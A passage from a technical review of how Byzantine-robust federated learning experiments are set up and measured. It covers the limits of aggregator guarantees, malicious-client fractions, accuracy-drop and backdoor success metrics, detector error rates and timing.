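If half the clients send one vector and half send another, the vectors alone cannot show which half is honest. A rule that uses only the vectors therefore needs an honest majority, so $f$ must be less than $n/2$. FLTrust avoids this limit because its root dataset gives the server something else to compare the updates with.

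The median works as long as fewer than half of the $n$ clients are malicious. If all $f$ malicious values lie below the honest ones, they come first in the sorted list. With 100 clients, the median is the average of the 50th and 51st values. If 49 clients are malicious, these are the two lowest honest values. If 50 are malicious, the 50th value is malicious and the attacker can move the median as far as it likes. The trimmed mean has the same limit, $2f < n$, because it must remove at least $f$ values from each end and still have some left to average.

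Krum's limit is slightly lower. Each score adds up the distances to $n-f-2$ neighbours, and in the worst case $f$ of these are malicious. At least one honest neighbour is certain to remain only if

$$n - f - 2 > f, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n > 2f + 2.$$

With ten clients, this allows three malicious ones. With four, the guarantee no longer holds, though Krum may still return a good update. With five, the attackers can control Krum's output. If the server sets $f = 5$, each score counts only three neighbours, and five malicious clients that send the same vector have four identical neighbours each. They all score zero, so Krum returns their vector.

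Bulyan has a much lower limit because it discards updates in two stages. It runs Krum repeatedly on a shrinking pool, and the last pool must hold $2f+3$ updates, so Bulyan can select at most $n-2f-2$ updates. It then drops another $2f$ values in each coordinate, which leaves $n-4f-2$ values to average. At least one value must remain, so $n$ must be at least $4f+3$.

The largest number of malicious clients that each guarantee allows is therefore:

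| Aggregator | 10 clients | 20 clients | 50 clients | 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean | 4 | 9 | 24 | 49 |
| Krum | 3 | 8 | 23 | 48 |
| Bulyan | 1 | 4 | 11 | 24 |

With 100 clients, Bulyan's guarantee holds for at most 24 malicious clients, so a test at 30% lies outside it. The rule cannot run as defined at 30%, because the version that averages $n-4f$ values would have to average −20 of them. Mai and colleagues nevertheless report results for Bulyan at 30%, including 87% accuracy on MNIST when the malicious clients send random noise. Such a run must either set $f$ below the true number of malicious clients or modify the rule, and readers need to know which.

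Zhang and colleagues list these limits in their summary of defences, yet their main FedSGD runs have 24 malicious clients out of 50, one more than Krum's guarantee allows and 13 more than Bulyan's. Their FedOpt runs have 4 out of 20, which is within every limit and the most Bulyan's allows. They conclude that model poisoning does more damage under FedSGD than under FedOpt, and attribute this to the training procedures. But the malicious fraction also differs, at 48% for FedSGD and 20% for FedOpt, so we can't tell from their main results how much of the difference in damage comes from the training procedures.

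Staying within a limit doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. These are worst-case bounds on $f$, and the proofs make assumptions about the data that many experiments violate. In Mai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the same noise attack lowered Bulyan's accuracy from 77% to 45% with 20% malicious clients, a fraction that its guarantee can cover.

### A larger fraction can also mean a stronger push

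Malicious clients can move the median even when they make up well under half of all clients. Suppose 20 of 100 clients send values just below the middle of the honest ones. The 50th and 51st values in the sorted list could then be as low as the 30th and 31st of the 80 honest values. If the honest values are normally distributed, this lowers the median by about 0.3 standard deviations.

The ALIE attack uses the same kind of calculation to choose how far its updates can lie from the honest mean. In the version that Zhang and colleagues give, the shift $z$ is the point at which the standard normal distribution function $\Phi$ reaches

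$$\Phi(z) = \frac{n - \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor}{n - f}.$$

With 100 clients, the numerator is always 49, while the denominator falls as more clients become malicious. With 20% malicious clients, for example, $49/80 = 0.6125$ and $z \approx 0.29$. Baruch and colleagues' older formula gives larger shifts.

| Malicious clients out of 100 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations, newer formula | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
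| Shift in standard deviations, older formula | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.23 |

An ALIE test with 40% malicious clients is much more than four times as severe as one with 10%. By the newer formula, the shift $z$ that each malicious client can apply to its update is about eight times as large. Under plain averaging, the aggregate moves by $z \cdot f/n$ standard deviations, which is about 0.011 at 10% and 0.36 at 40%, a 32-fold increase.

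This also affects the comparison between FedSGD and FedOpt. ALIE's formula gives a shift of 1.43 standard deviations for FedSGD, with 24 malicious clients out of 50, but only 0.16 for FedOpt, with 4 out of 20. A larger shift doesn't always do more harm, though. On MNIST with the IID split, Zhang and colleagues found an average accuracy under ALIE of 88.7% with FedSGD and 53.1% with FedOpt.

Not every attack gains in this way. Min-Max sets the size of its shift from the distances between honest updates. If the attacker can see all of those updates, extra malicious clients add weight to the attack but don't let it shift each malicious update any farther. If the attacker sees only its own clients' updates, extra clients also improve its estimate of how much honest updates vary.

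This matters most in small experiments. Feng and colleagues use ten clients, and their attackers see only the malicious clients' models. The lowest fraction they test, 10%, gives one malicious client. Attacks such as ALIE and Min-Max rely on an estimate of how much honest updates differ, which can't be calculated from one client's model.

### What happens when the server has the wrong number?

The trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan and DnC all need the server to supply a value of $f$, while the median and FLTrust don't. In most simulations the server receives the true value. Mozaffari and colleagues, for example, assume that the server knows the exact number of malicious clients in every round when it uses the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, though they acknowledge that this number can be difficult to estimate.

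The table uses the earlier ten-client example, in which the right answer is 1.0 and the two malicious clients send either −10 or 0.7. It compares a server that correctly sets $f=2$ with one that underestimates the number of malicious clients and sets $f=1$. Multi-Krum averages $n-f$ updates, and DnC discards $f$.

| Aggregator | Both send −10, server sets 2 | Both send −10, server sets 1 | Both send 0.7, server sets 2 | Both send 0.7, server sets 1 |
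|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.917 | −0.41 | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.0 | −0.22 | 0.863 | 0.9 |
| DnC | 1.0 | −0.22 | 0.863 | 0.9 |

Against the crude attack, setting the value too low makes three of the four rules fail badly, because one −10 remains in the average. Krum is unaffected because it returns a single update and the honest updates still have the closest neighbours. Against the subtle attack, all four rules do slightly better when the value is too low. For every rule except Krum, this is because it now keeps the honest 1.2.

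The true $f$ is therefore not always the best setting. Against large outliers, setting $f$ too high is usually safer than setting it too low, but it discards honest updates, often the unusual ones needed for training on non-IID data. With $k=4$, the trimmed mean in this example would average only the two middle values, giving the median.

Giving some aggregators the true $f$ also complicates comparison with those that don't use it, because a real server wouldn't know $f$. Running the same attack with the aggregators' value of $f$ set too low and then too high would be a useful check.

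### The population and the round

In a cross-silo simulation, the fraction of malicious clients is the same in every round. When the server samples clients from a population that is 20% malicious, the malicious fraction in a given round may be far from 20%.

Take 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and a server that picks 10 at random each round. The probability of picking exactly $k$ malicious clients follows the hypergeometric distribution:

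$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{80}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}}.$$

| Malicious clients in the round | Share of rounds | Guarantees that this number exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | none |
| 1 | 26.8% | none |
| 2 | 31.8% | Bulyan |
| 3 | 20.9% | Bulyan |
| 4 | 8.4% | Bulyan, Krum |
| 5 or more | 2.5% | Bulyan, Krum, median, trimmed mean |

A round contains two malicious clients on average, which every rule except Bulyan tolerates. But about 11% of rounds contain four or more, which exceeds Krum's limit, and about 2.5% contain five or more, which is enough to control the median. Over 100 rounds of training, there is a 92% chance that at least one round has five or more malicious clients, and the damage carries over because the next round continues from the same model. Bulyan tolerates only one malicious client out of ten, so its guarantee does not hold in 64% of rounds.

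Sampling also makes the number of malicious clients vary between rounds, so no fixed $f$ is always right. If the server always assumes the average of two, it underestimates the number in 32% of rounds. Assuming four would reduce that to 2.5%, but Krum's guarantee doesn't hold for four malicious clients out of ten.

The malicious fraction varies less from round to round when more clients are sampled. If 20% of all clients are malicious, the fraction in a sample of 10 from 100 has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. In its cross-device test, *XFED* samples 500 of 50,000 clients per round, which lowers the standard deviation to 1.8 points. Mozaffari and colleagues sample 25 clients per round. If 300 of 1,000 clients are malicious, about 4% of such rounds include more than 11 malicious clients, which is Krum's limit. That is roughly 80 of the 2,000 rounds they run on CIFAR-10.

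Some authors avoid the problem by defining the fraction within each round. Gong and colleagues assume that the attacker controls up to 20% of the selected clients in each iteration. This makes the conditions more uniform, but it also means that malicious clients can never form a majority in a round by chance. A result under this definition may therefore not hold when 20% of the whole client population is malicious.

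Decentralised learning has a similar complication. Feng and colleagues connect their ten clients in a ring, so each client combines its own model with those of two neighbours. If an honest client has one malicious neighbour, one third of the models it combines are malicious. If both neighbours are malicious, the fraction is two thirds. The headline figure of 40% applies to the network as a whole and doesn't match the fraction at any individual client.

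### Compromised clients, fake clients and poisoned images

An attacker can compromise existing clients or register fake ones. Each compromised client has real training data and reduces the number of honest clients by one. A fake client adds to the total number of clients and has no real data. To make up a fraction $p$ of all clients when $H$ are honest, the attacker needs $pH/(1-p)$ fakes. With 1,000 honest clients, that is about 111 fakes for 10% and 429 for 30%. Reaching 30% by compromising clients takes only 300 of the 1,000, but leaves the honest clients with roughly 30% less data in total.

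Mozaffari and colleagues also consider a mixture of compromised and fake clients. The attacker compromises a few clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives the generated images to many fake clients. In the paper's example, one compromised client and 111 fake clients join 999 honest ones, so 112 of 1,111 clients are malicious, or about 10%. The paper's results tables list 110 fake clients instead, which makes the fraction exactly 10%.

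The following table gives the accuracy drops they measured on CIFAR-10 with about 10% malicious clients. Each drop is the aggregator's highest accuracy without an attack minus its highest accuracy under attack, in percentage points.

| Malicious clients | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | 27.0 | 39.8 | 1.3 |
| 1 compromised, 110 fake | 42.5 | 54.2 | 35.2 |
| 5 compromised, 106 fake | 42.6 | 55.8 | 47.8 |
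| 100 compromised | 43.0 | 55.8 | 49.3 |

At the same fraction, Multi-Krum thus loses anywhere from 1 to 49 points. The rows differ in the attack as well as the type of client. The first row uses MPAF, which needs no data and pushes the shared model towards a randomly initialised one, while the other rows use an attack optimised against the aggregator.

Another of their experiments makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the 5 compromised and 106 fake clients and changing only the images that the fakes used. Multi-Krum lost 6.5 points when the fakes used copies of the compromised clients' images and 47.8 when they used images from the generator. They suggest that copied images produce updates too similar to one another to be useful for planning an effective attack.

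The cost to the attacker also varies. Mozaffari and colleagues assume that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in a hundred runs the target application, so 100 compromised clients cost $10,000, while 112 fake clients cost $112. These prices are rough, but the malicious-client fraction does not measure the attacker's effort.

In one results table, *XFED* uses the percentage to mean injected fake clients for the MPAF and PoisonedFL attacks and compromised clients for the other attacks. When clients are injected, readers should also check whether the denominator includes them. Adding 20 fake clients to 100 honest ones makes 16.7% of the new total malicious, and reaching 20% takes 25 fake clients.

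Data poisoning involves another fraction, the share of a malicious client's images that the attacker has altered. In most of their backdoor experiments, Zhang and colleagues poison 20 images in each batch of 64, or about 31%. If all clients hold equal amounts of data, about 6% of all training images are poisoned when 4 of 20 clients are malicious, and 15% when 24 of 50 are. A statement such as "20% poisoning" could refer to the share of clients that are malicious, the share of images altered on each malicious client, or the share of images altered overall.

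### Why a sweep says more than one value

A sweep measures accuracy at several fractions, ideally starting from zero. Mai and colleagues report the following accuracies on CIFAR-10, where the malicious clients send noise with a standard deviation of 200. BREA is an earlier system that compares updates by distance, much as Krum does, without revealing them to the server. RFLPA applies FLTrust's rule with similar protection for the updates.

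| Aggregator or system | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 76% | 14% | 13% | 13% |
| Bulyan | 77% | 73% | 45% | 27% |
| Trimmed mean | 76% | 57% | 51% | 47% |
| BREA | 70% | 69% | 68% | 68% |
| RFLPA | 74% | 70% | 70% | 69% |

A paper that tested only 10% malicious clients would rank Bulyan first, but at 20% Bulyan falls behind the trimmed mean. Results at 0% are also needed to separate the effect of the aggregator from the effect of the attack. With no malicious clients, BREA starts six points below the mean, and it loses only two points over the whole sweep, so most of its disadvantage would remain if nobody attacked.

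A fraction can also be too high to be informative. In the experiments of Mozaffari and colleagues, the median's best CIFAR-10 accuracy was 76.1% without an attack. Under the attack with compromised clients, it fell to 48.0% at a malicious fraction of 5%, 33.1% at 10%, 10.6% at 20% and 10.0% at 30%. An accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing, so it can't get meaningfully worse. At a fraction of 30%, the mixed attacks also reduce accuracy to about 10%, and the differences between them disappear.

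The spacing between the tested fractions also matters. On MNIST with 50 clients, Zhang and colleagues found that Krum's average accuracy fell by about 35% between malicious fractions of 10% and 48%, while FLTrust and DnC lost only about 1%. They tested only 20% in between, so their results can't show whether Krum's accuracy declined steadily or collapsed near 46%, where its guarantee ends.

More malicious clients usually do more damage, but not always. FoolsGold is a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another, on the assumption that malicious clients behave alike. In the MNIST sweep of *XFED*, it did badly with few attackers, improved as their number grew and then got worse again. A likely explanation is that a few attackers provide too little similarity to detect, while a large group can do harm even at reduced weight. Testing only one fraction could have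 made FoolsGold look strong or weak, depending on which fraction was used.

The aggregator may change with the malicious fraction. If the server always receives the true number of malicious clients, $f$, then with 100 clients Krum scores each update by its distances to 88 neighbours at 10% and 68 at 30%, and the trimmed mean averages 80 values at 10% and 40 at 30%. Accuracy need not fall steadily as the fraction rises, because the rule changes slightly along with the number of attackers.

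This matters most when the malicious fraction is zero. With $f=0$, the trimmed mean removes nothing and becomes the ordinary mean, so its accuracy without an attack doesn't show how much accuracy trimming loses. A server set to tolerate up to 20 malicious clients would trim 20 values from each end even when every client is honest. To measure the accuracy lost to trimming, the experimenter has to keep the same setting in the run without attackers.

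## How should the loss of accuracy be measured?

The simplest measure of an untargeted attack is accuracy under attack, the share of ordinary test images that the shared model classifies correctly after training with malicious clients. The lower the accuracy, the stronger the attack. *MPAF* (2022) uses this measure. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024), the paper on the PoisonedFL attack, instead reports the testing error rate, which is 100% minus the accuracy and therefore rises as the attack gets stronger.

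Neither number separates the harm done by the attack from the mistakes that the model would have made anyway. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), giving honest clients more data raised the shared model's accuracy but had no clear effect on how much accuracy the attacks took away. To isolate the attack, experimenters compare the accuracy under attack, $a_{\text{attack}}$, with the accuracy of a run without attackers, $a_{\text{clean}}$:

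$$\text{accuracy drop} = a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{attack}}, \qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{attack}}}{a_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Many papers report an "attack impact", but the term has two meanings. Mozaffari and colleagues use it for the accuracy drop in percentage points, while Gong and colleagues use it for the relative drop. In Mozaffari's CIFAR-10 experiments, the median's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 33.1% when about 10% of clients were compromised. That is an attack impact of 43.0 points by the first definition and 56.5% by the second. Gong and colleagues report an overall attack impact of 53.23%, which would mean a drop of about 43 points from a clean accuracy of 80%, but only about 32 points from 60%.

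### Which round counts?

The server produces a new model every round, so an experiment yields a series of accuracies, which researchers have to reduce to one number to report in a table. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026), which combines robust aggregators with a blockchain, reports the accuracy in the last round, the highest accuracy in any round and the mean over the last ten rounds. Without an attack, the three measures hardly differ. For Krum on CIFAR-10, they are 84%, 84% and 83%.

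Under attack, the measured accuracy can vary widely depending on which rounds are used. Suppose a model reaches 70% accuracy in round 40 of 100 and then becomes unstable, with accuracies of 35, 22, 41, 28, 50, 31, 25, 44, 30 and 54% in the last ten rounds. Without the attack, the same set-up levels off at 80%.

| Measure | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|
| Best round | 70% | 10 points |
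| Last round | 54% | 26 points |
| Mean of last ten rounds | 36% | 44 points |

In their ByzFL library, González and colleagues record the highest accuracy reached during training under each attack, then take the lowest of these values across attacks. Mozaffari and colleagues also report the highest accuracy. Reporting the highest accuracy makes sense if the server has clean validation data and can keep the best model. But many robust aggregators are meant for servers without any data, which couldn't identify the best round.

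Choosing the round with the highest test accuracy also inflates the result, especially in long or unstable runs. If each round's accuracy varied independently around 60%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 100 rounds would be about 65%. When the attack makes training less stable, comparing the best clean round with the best attacked round doesn't remove this bias, because the attacked run's accuracy is inflated more.

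Reporting only the best round's accuracy would also hide most of a slow decline, such as the one in *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026). The paper tests banking and healthcare models with 25% malicious clients and a clean accuracy of 0.84. Its proposed method, which adds noise to protect privacy, at first performs about as well as a robust method without noise, but its accuracy gradually falls to about 0.65, roughly where plain FedAvg ends.

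The last round is a fairer measure of what the server ends up with, but in an unstable run it depends on luck. In the example, stopping one round earlier would have given 30% instead of 54%. An average over the last rounds is steadier, but it may not be labelled as an average. In *FedZMG* (2026), a paper on training without attackers, "Final Accuracy" means the average over the last 100 rounds.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, propose to report both the mean and the spread of the degradation over the last 10% of rounds. If $d_t$ is the clean accuracy minus the attacked accuracy in round $t$, and $K$ is the number of rounds in this tail, the two measures are

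$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \text{tail}} d_t, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \text{tail}} (d_t - \bar{d})^2}.$$

In the example, the mean degradation is 44 points and the spread is 10.3 points. An attack that held accuracy at exactly 36% would have the same mean and a spread of zero. Chen and colleagues call the spread a variance, but their formula takes a square root, so it is a standard deviation.

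The paper's printed formula for the corresponding backdoor measure also has a small counting error. With 100 rounds, it adds the eleven values from rounds 90 to 100 but divides by ten, so a constant success rate of 90% would come out as 99%. Dividing by the number of rounds added corrects this. The degradation measures are also untested so far, since the paper defines them for untargeted attacks but gives results only for backdoors.

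The spread within one run does not measure how much the result would change with another seed. *LiBRA* (2026), a paper on choosing clients by their models' raw outputs, reports the median of three repetitions, each averaged over the last ten rounds. The number after its ± sign is the median standard deviation within a run, which readers could mistake for the variation between repetitions.

Averages can also leave out the worst runs. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) averages accuracy over the last ten rounds and does not substitute an earlier, better accuracy when a run collapses. But its averages include only the seeds that reached the planned end of training. Krum's 64.0% under ALIE on MNIST comes from three of five seeds, as the paper clearly marks. Leaving out the other two probably overstates Krum's accuracy.

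### The baseline can decide the ranking

Suppose that FedAvg with the ordinary mean reaches 82% without an attack. Two robust aggregators, A and B, then go through the same attack:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Accuracy under attack | 66% | 64% |
| Drop from its own clean accuracy | 14 points | 6 points |
| Relative drop from its own clean accuracy | 17.5% | 8.6% |
| Drop from the clean FedAvg accuracy | 16 points | 18 points |

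Measured against FedAvg without an attack, aggregator A loses 16 points of accuracy, 2 from replacing the mean and 14 from the attack. Aggregator B does slightly worse, losing 12 points from replacing the mean and 6 from the attack, for a total of 18. If each aggregator is instead compared with its own accuracy without an attack, B looks much more robust, because the 12 points it had already lost are left out. In this example, accuracy gives no reason to choose B, since A is more accurate both with and without the attack.

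Gaps of this size do occur. In *Resilient Federated Chain*, a pre-trained network on CIFAR-10 without an attack reached 97% with FedAvg, 84% with Krum and 81% with a simplified Bulyan that averages five updates. If Krum then kept 80% under attack, a paper could truthfully report a drop of 4 points from Krum's accuracy without an attack or 17 points from FedAvg's. The ranking did reverse in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's AlexNet runs, where Krum's accuracy fell less than the trimmed mean's under ALIE but ended lower.

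Measuring the loss from an aggregator's own clean accuracy shows how much the attack changed that system, which is usually the quantity of interest in an attack paper. If all aggregators share one baseline, the loss instead combines the effects of the aggregator and the attack. This combined loss always ranks aggregators in the same order as their accuracy under attack, so it adds no information about the ranking.

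*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, separately measures the accuracy lost to a defence by training a model from scratch with the defence on and no attackers. The aggregator's settings, including its assumed number of attackers, should be the same as in the attacked run.

The best practice is to report the raw accuracy of both the mean and the robust aggregator, each with and without the attack. Readers can calculate any drop from these accuracies, but can't recover them from a drop alone. The mean's accuracy under attack is easy to forget, but it shows whether a defence was needed at all. Sun and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a version of federated learning that gives more weight to clients with high loss. Under sign flipping, its accuracy was higher without a robust aggregator (76.5%) than with the trimmed mean (59.7%) or Krum (44.7%).

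Each round had ten honest clients and four malicious ones. If the malicious clients' reversed updates were about as long as the honest ones, the average would still point in the right direction but be (10 − 4)/14, or 43%, as long as an honest average, so training would slow down but not reverse.

### Floors and ceilings

A model that gives every image the same answer scores exactly 10% on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, whose test sets are balanced. On MNIST, a model that always answers "one" scores 11.35%, because 1,135 of the 10,000 test images show a one. Sun and colleagues report accuracies that indicate collapse under the IPM attack, 11.2% on MNIST and 10.9% on CIFAR-10, for BOBA, an aggregator designed for clients with different mixes of classes.

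A model can score far below 10% only by being systematically wrong, for instance by learning swapped labels. Most attacks don't do this, so the floor of roughly 10% limits the drop they can cause. A model that falls from 97% to 10% loses 87 points, and one that falls from 70% to 10% loses 60, though both end up useless. The relative drops, 90% and 86%, are closer but not equal.

On easy tasks the difficulty is the opposite, and a small drop in accuracy can hide a large relative increase in errors. Khan and colleagues trained an MNIST model to 98% accuracy with FedAvg, and the Fang attack lowered it to 96%. This two-point loss doubled the error rate, from 2% to 4%. The same loss from 70% would raise the error rate only from 30% to 32%. For tasks where accuracy is close to 100%, error rates are therefore worth reporting alongside accuracy, and differences of a few tenths of a point between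 aggregators need many runs to establish.

Accuracy also does not measure how confident the model is, so it can stay high while test loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, gets worse. In *Resilient Federated Chain*, Krum's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST without an attack finished at its best value, 86%, but its test loss had risen from a minimum of 0.56 to 1.70.

### Which classes and clients bear the loss?

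An untargeted attack aims to lower accuracy on all classes, but it may not lower it evenly. When Khan and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with the trimmed mean, the Fang attack reduced overall accuracy from 70.8% to 42.7%. Accuracy on class zero, the airplanes, fell from 75.8% to 17.3%, a loss of 58.5 points, while the other nine classes lost about 25 points on average.

They then removed 90% of the images from every class except airplanes:

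| Accuracy | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, balanced data | 70.8% | 42.7% |
| Overall, unbalanced data | 68% | 48% |
| Mean of the ten class accuracies, unbalanced data | 52% | 27% |
| Airplanes only, unbalanced data | 86.2% | 64.3% |

Overall accuracy made the model trained on unbalanced data look more resistant to the attack, at 48% against 42.7%, because more than half of its images were airplanes, which it still recognised fairly well. The mean of the class accuracies, which gives each class the same weight, shows that this model was already weak before the attack and much weaker afterwards. On balanced test data this mean equals overall accuracy, so it adds nothing to most CIFAR-10 tables, but the separate class accuracies still add information.

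The same applies to clients. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each client is a real writer, Khan and colleagues saw global accuracy fall from 82% to 66% under attack. Clients' accuracies clustered around the global figure without the attack, but most were below the global figure with it. Only two of the 50 defence papers they surveyed (4%) evaluated clients separately.

Sun and colleagues report global accuracy and the accuracy for the worst-off 10% of clients. Under the attack that hurt it most on CIFAR-10, FLTrust had a global accuracy of 43.8%, but only 30.5% for these clients. When BOBA's global accuracy fell to 10.9%, accuracy for its worst-off clients was 0.7%. The 10% floor on global accuracy doesn't apply to individual clients, because a model that always answers "airplane" is always wrong for a client who has no pictures of airplanes.

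### How often does the backdoor work?

For backdoors, experimenters report the attack success rate (ASR) alongside ordinary accuracy:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class}}{\text{all triggered images from other classes}}.$$

To calculate it, *BadFU* (2025) first removes every test image that belongs to the attacker's target class.

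Some papers don't mention excluding images from the target class. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) defines the rate as the share of all backdoor inputs assigned to the target. In *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025), any test image can receive the trigger, whatever its class. If target-class images are included, each one the model classifies correctly counts as a successful attack. With ten balanced classes, a perfect model that ignores the trigger scores 10% when these images are included and 0% on ASR, which excludes them.

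If the model still recognises every triggered image from the target class, the two are related by

$$\text{count over all images} = 0.1 + 0.9 \times \text{ASR}.$$

Counting test samples from the target class raises an ASR of 90% only to 91%, but it raises an ASR of 2% to 11.8%, and defence papers often compare values in this low range. Zhang and colleagues divide by the number of poisoned test samples, without making clear whether these include the target class. On IID MNIST under FedSGD, they report an average ASR of 10.0% for SignGuard, a defence that filters updates by the signs of their values. Depending on the definition, this could be a weak backdoor or none at all. Readers also cannot always rely on the label, as an audit has found a mislabelled success rate.

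Even with the right definition, the ASR of a model trained without the attack isn't always zero. A clean model with 70% accuracy misclassifies 30% of images. If these errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the model assigns about 3.3% of the images from other classes to the target class. Measuring this baseline shows how much of the ASR under attack is due to ordinary error.

The choice of round matters here too. Chen and colleagues select ten of 100 clients each round and make 1% to 10% of clients malicious. With five malicious clients, 58% of rounds would include none of them, so the final ASR may depend on how recently a malicious client took part. They therefore report the mean and standard deviation of both ASR and ordinary accuracy over the last 10% of rounds. On CIFAR-10, ASR fluctuated strongly for some attacks with a high mean ASR.

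Other papers report the peak and average ASR separately. *FedBAP* (2025) gives the average and the highest ASR over the last 20 rounds. *BackFed* averages ASR over the last 30 rounds in which the attack is active, and also reports the highest ASR in any round and the backdoor's lifespan, which is the number of rounds after the attack stops during which ASR stays above 50%. A short peak may be enough for an attacker who needs the backdoor once, so the highest ASR is useful as long as readers don't mistake it for the typical one.

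### Can accuracy and ASR share one score?

Zhang and colleagues combine ordinary accuracy and ASR into a score for the attacker and another for the defender:

$$\text{attack score} = \frac{a_{\text{attack}}}{a_{\text{clean}}} + \text{ASR}, \qquad \text{defence score} = \frac{a_{\text{attack}}}{a_{\text{clean}}} + 1 - \text{ASR}.$$

The attack score is the sum of the accuracy ratio and the ASR, so a successful backdoor, which keeps the first near 1 and brings the second near 1, scores about 2. However, a high value of one term can make up for a low value of the other. An attack that makes the model assign every image to the target class has an accuracy ratio of about 0.1 and an ASR of 1.0, so it scores 1.1 even though the model is obviously broken. An attack that leaves accuracy unchanged but succeeds on only one image in ten also scores 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1.

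If the count includes images from the target class, even an attack that does nothing scores 1.1 against a perfect model.

Zhang and colleagues' own averages include a milder case. On IID MNIST under their FedOpt procedure, average accuracy without an attack was 98.5%. Model replacement lowered it to 61.4% and had an ASR of 58.4%, while label flipping lowered it to 91.4% and had an ASR of 25.5%. Their scores are nearly equal, at about 1.21 and 1.18, but an operator would notice model replacement much sooner.

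The defence score has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues report that the best defences score about 1.75 out of 2. A defence could reach that score by preserving all of the accuracy and letting a quarter of triggered images through, or by blocking the backdoor completely but losing a quarter of the accuracy. Separate columns for accuracy and ASR would distinguish these very different defences and take up little more space.

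### Errors made by detectors

Some defences decide which clients are malicious and exclude them, so they can be wrong in two ways. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest clients that the detector flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of malicious clients that it misses. If a fraction $p$ of clients is malicious and the server removes everyone flagged, the malicious fraction among those who remain is

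$$p' = \frac{p \cdot \text{FNR}}{p \cdot \text{FNR} + (1-p)(1-\text{FPR})}.$$

Khan and colleagues measured both rates for FLDetector under an attack designed to evade it. FLDetector flags clients whose updates differ from what the server predicted from their past behaviour. The last column below applies the formula to their results with 20% malicious clients and FedSGD.

| Dataset | FPR | FNR | Malicious fraction after removal |
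|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.45 | 1.00 | 31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.62 | 0.30 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 11% |
| FEMNIST | 0.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

On MNIST, the detector removed almost half of the honest clients and none of the attackers, so attackers made up a larger share of the clients that remained. On Fashion-MNIST, it caught 70% of the attackers but removed so many honest clients that the malicious fraction barely fell. On FEMNIST, its FPR was zero only because it flagged no clients at all.

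Detection errors also harm methods that rely on the detector. FedRecover is designed to repair a poisoned model using stored updates from the clients that a detector has cleared. On FEMNIST, an attack had lowered accuracy from 82% to 66%, and the repaired model reached 67% when the detector's false positive and false negative rates were both 0.3.

*BackFed* reports precision, the share of flagged clients that are malicious, and recall, which is 1 − FNR. Precision depends heavily on the number of attackers. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, a detector with an FPR and an FNR of 10% flags on average 18 malicious and 8 honest clients, so its precision is 69%. If only one of the 100 is malicious, it flags on average 0.9 malicious and 9.9 honest clients, and its precision is 8%. *BackFed* therefore measures false alarms separately in rounds without malicious clients.

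Aggregators that select updates can be scored in the same way, but the rates need careful interpretation. With 100 clients of whom 20 are malicious, Krum has an FNR of zero whenever it selects an honest update, and an FPR of 79/80, or 99%, because it discards all the other honest ones. *LiBRA* counts the rounds in which a rule admits at least one malicious client. Under a backdoor attack with a one-pixel trigger, Krum never did so in 90 rounds, while Bulyan did in 24. Bulyan still kept the attack's success rate below 40% in ten of the paper's eleven test configurations, so admitting a malicious client does not always mean that its attack succeeds.

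## What do reported times measure?

A robust aggregator that preserves accuracy may still be too slow to use, so many papers also report a time or an "overhead". Some papers time only the server's aggregation in one round, some time how long the attacker takes to compute its malicious update, and some time the whole training run. Others count the rounds a model needs to reach a target accuracy, which isn't a time. A method can look fast by one measure and slow by another.

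### From one round to a whole run

In synchronous training, the server waits for every selected client before it aggregates. If client $i$ needs time $T_i$ to download the model, train it and upload its update, a round takes

$$T_{\text{round}} = \max_i T_i + T_{\text{agg}}.$$

A simulation on one computer often trains the clients one after another, so its training time per round is the sum of the clients' times instead of the maximum. If each of 100 clients takes 2 seconds and the aggregator takes 1, the simulated round takes 201 seconds, of which aggregation is 0.5%. On 100 separate devices, the round would take 3 seconds, and aggregation would be a third of it. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* concludes that aggregation time is negligible compared with client training. That is reasonable for the plain averaging it uses, but a slower rule could add noticeably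 to the round time when clients train in parallel.

Total time also depends on the simulation software. *BackFed* trains several clients at once on four A5000 graphics cards. With 100 clients per round on CIFAR-10, it ran more than seven times as fast as the benchmark software of Zhang and colleagues. This speedup is useful to researchers, but it does not affect how fast a deployed system would run.

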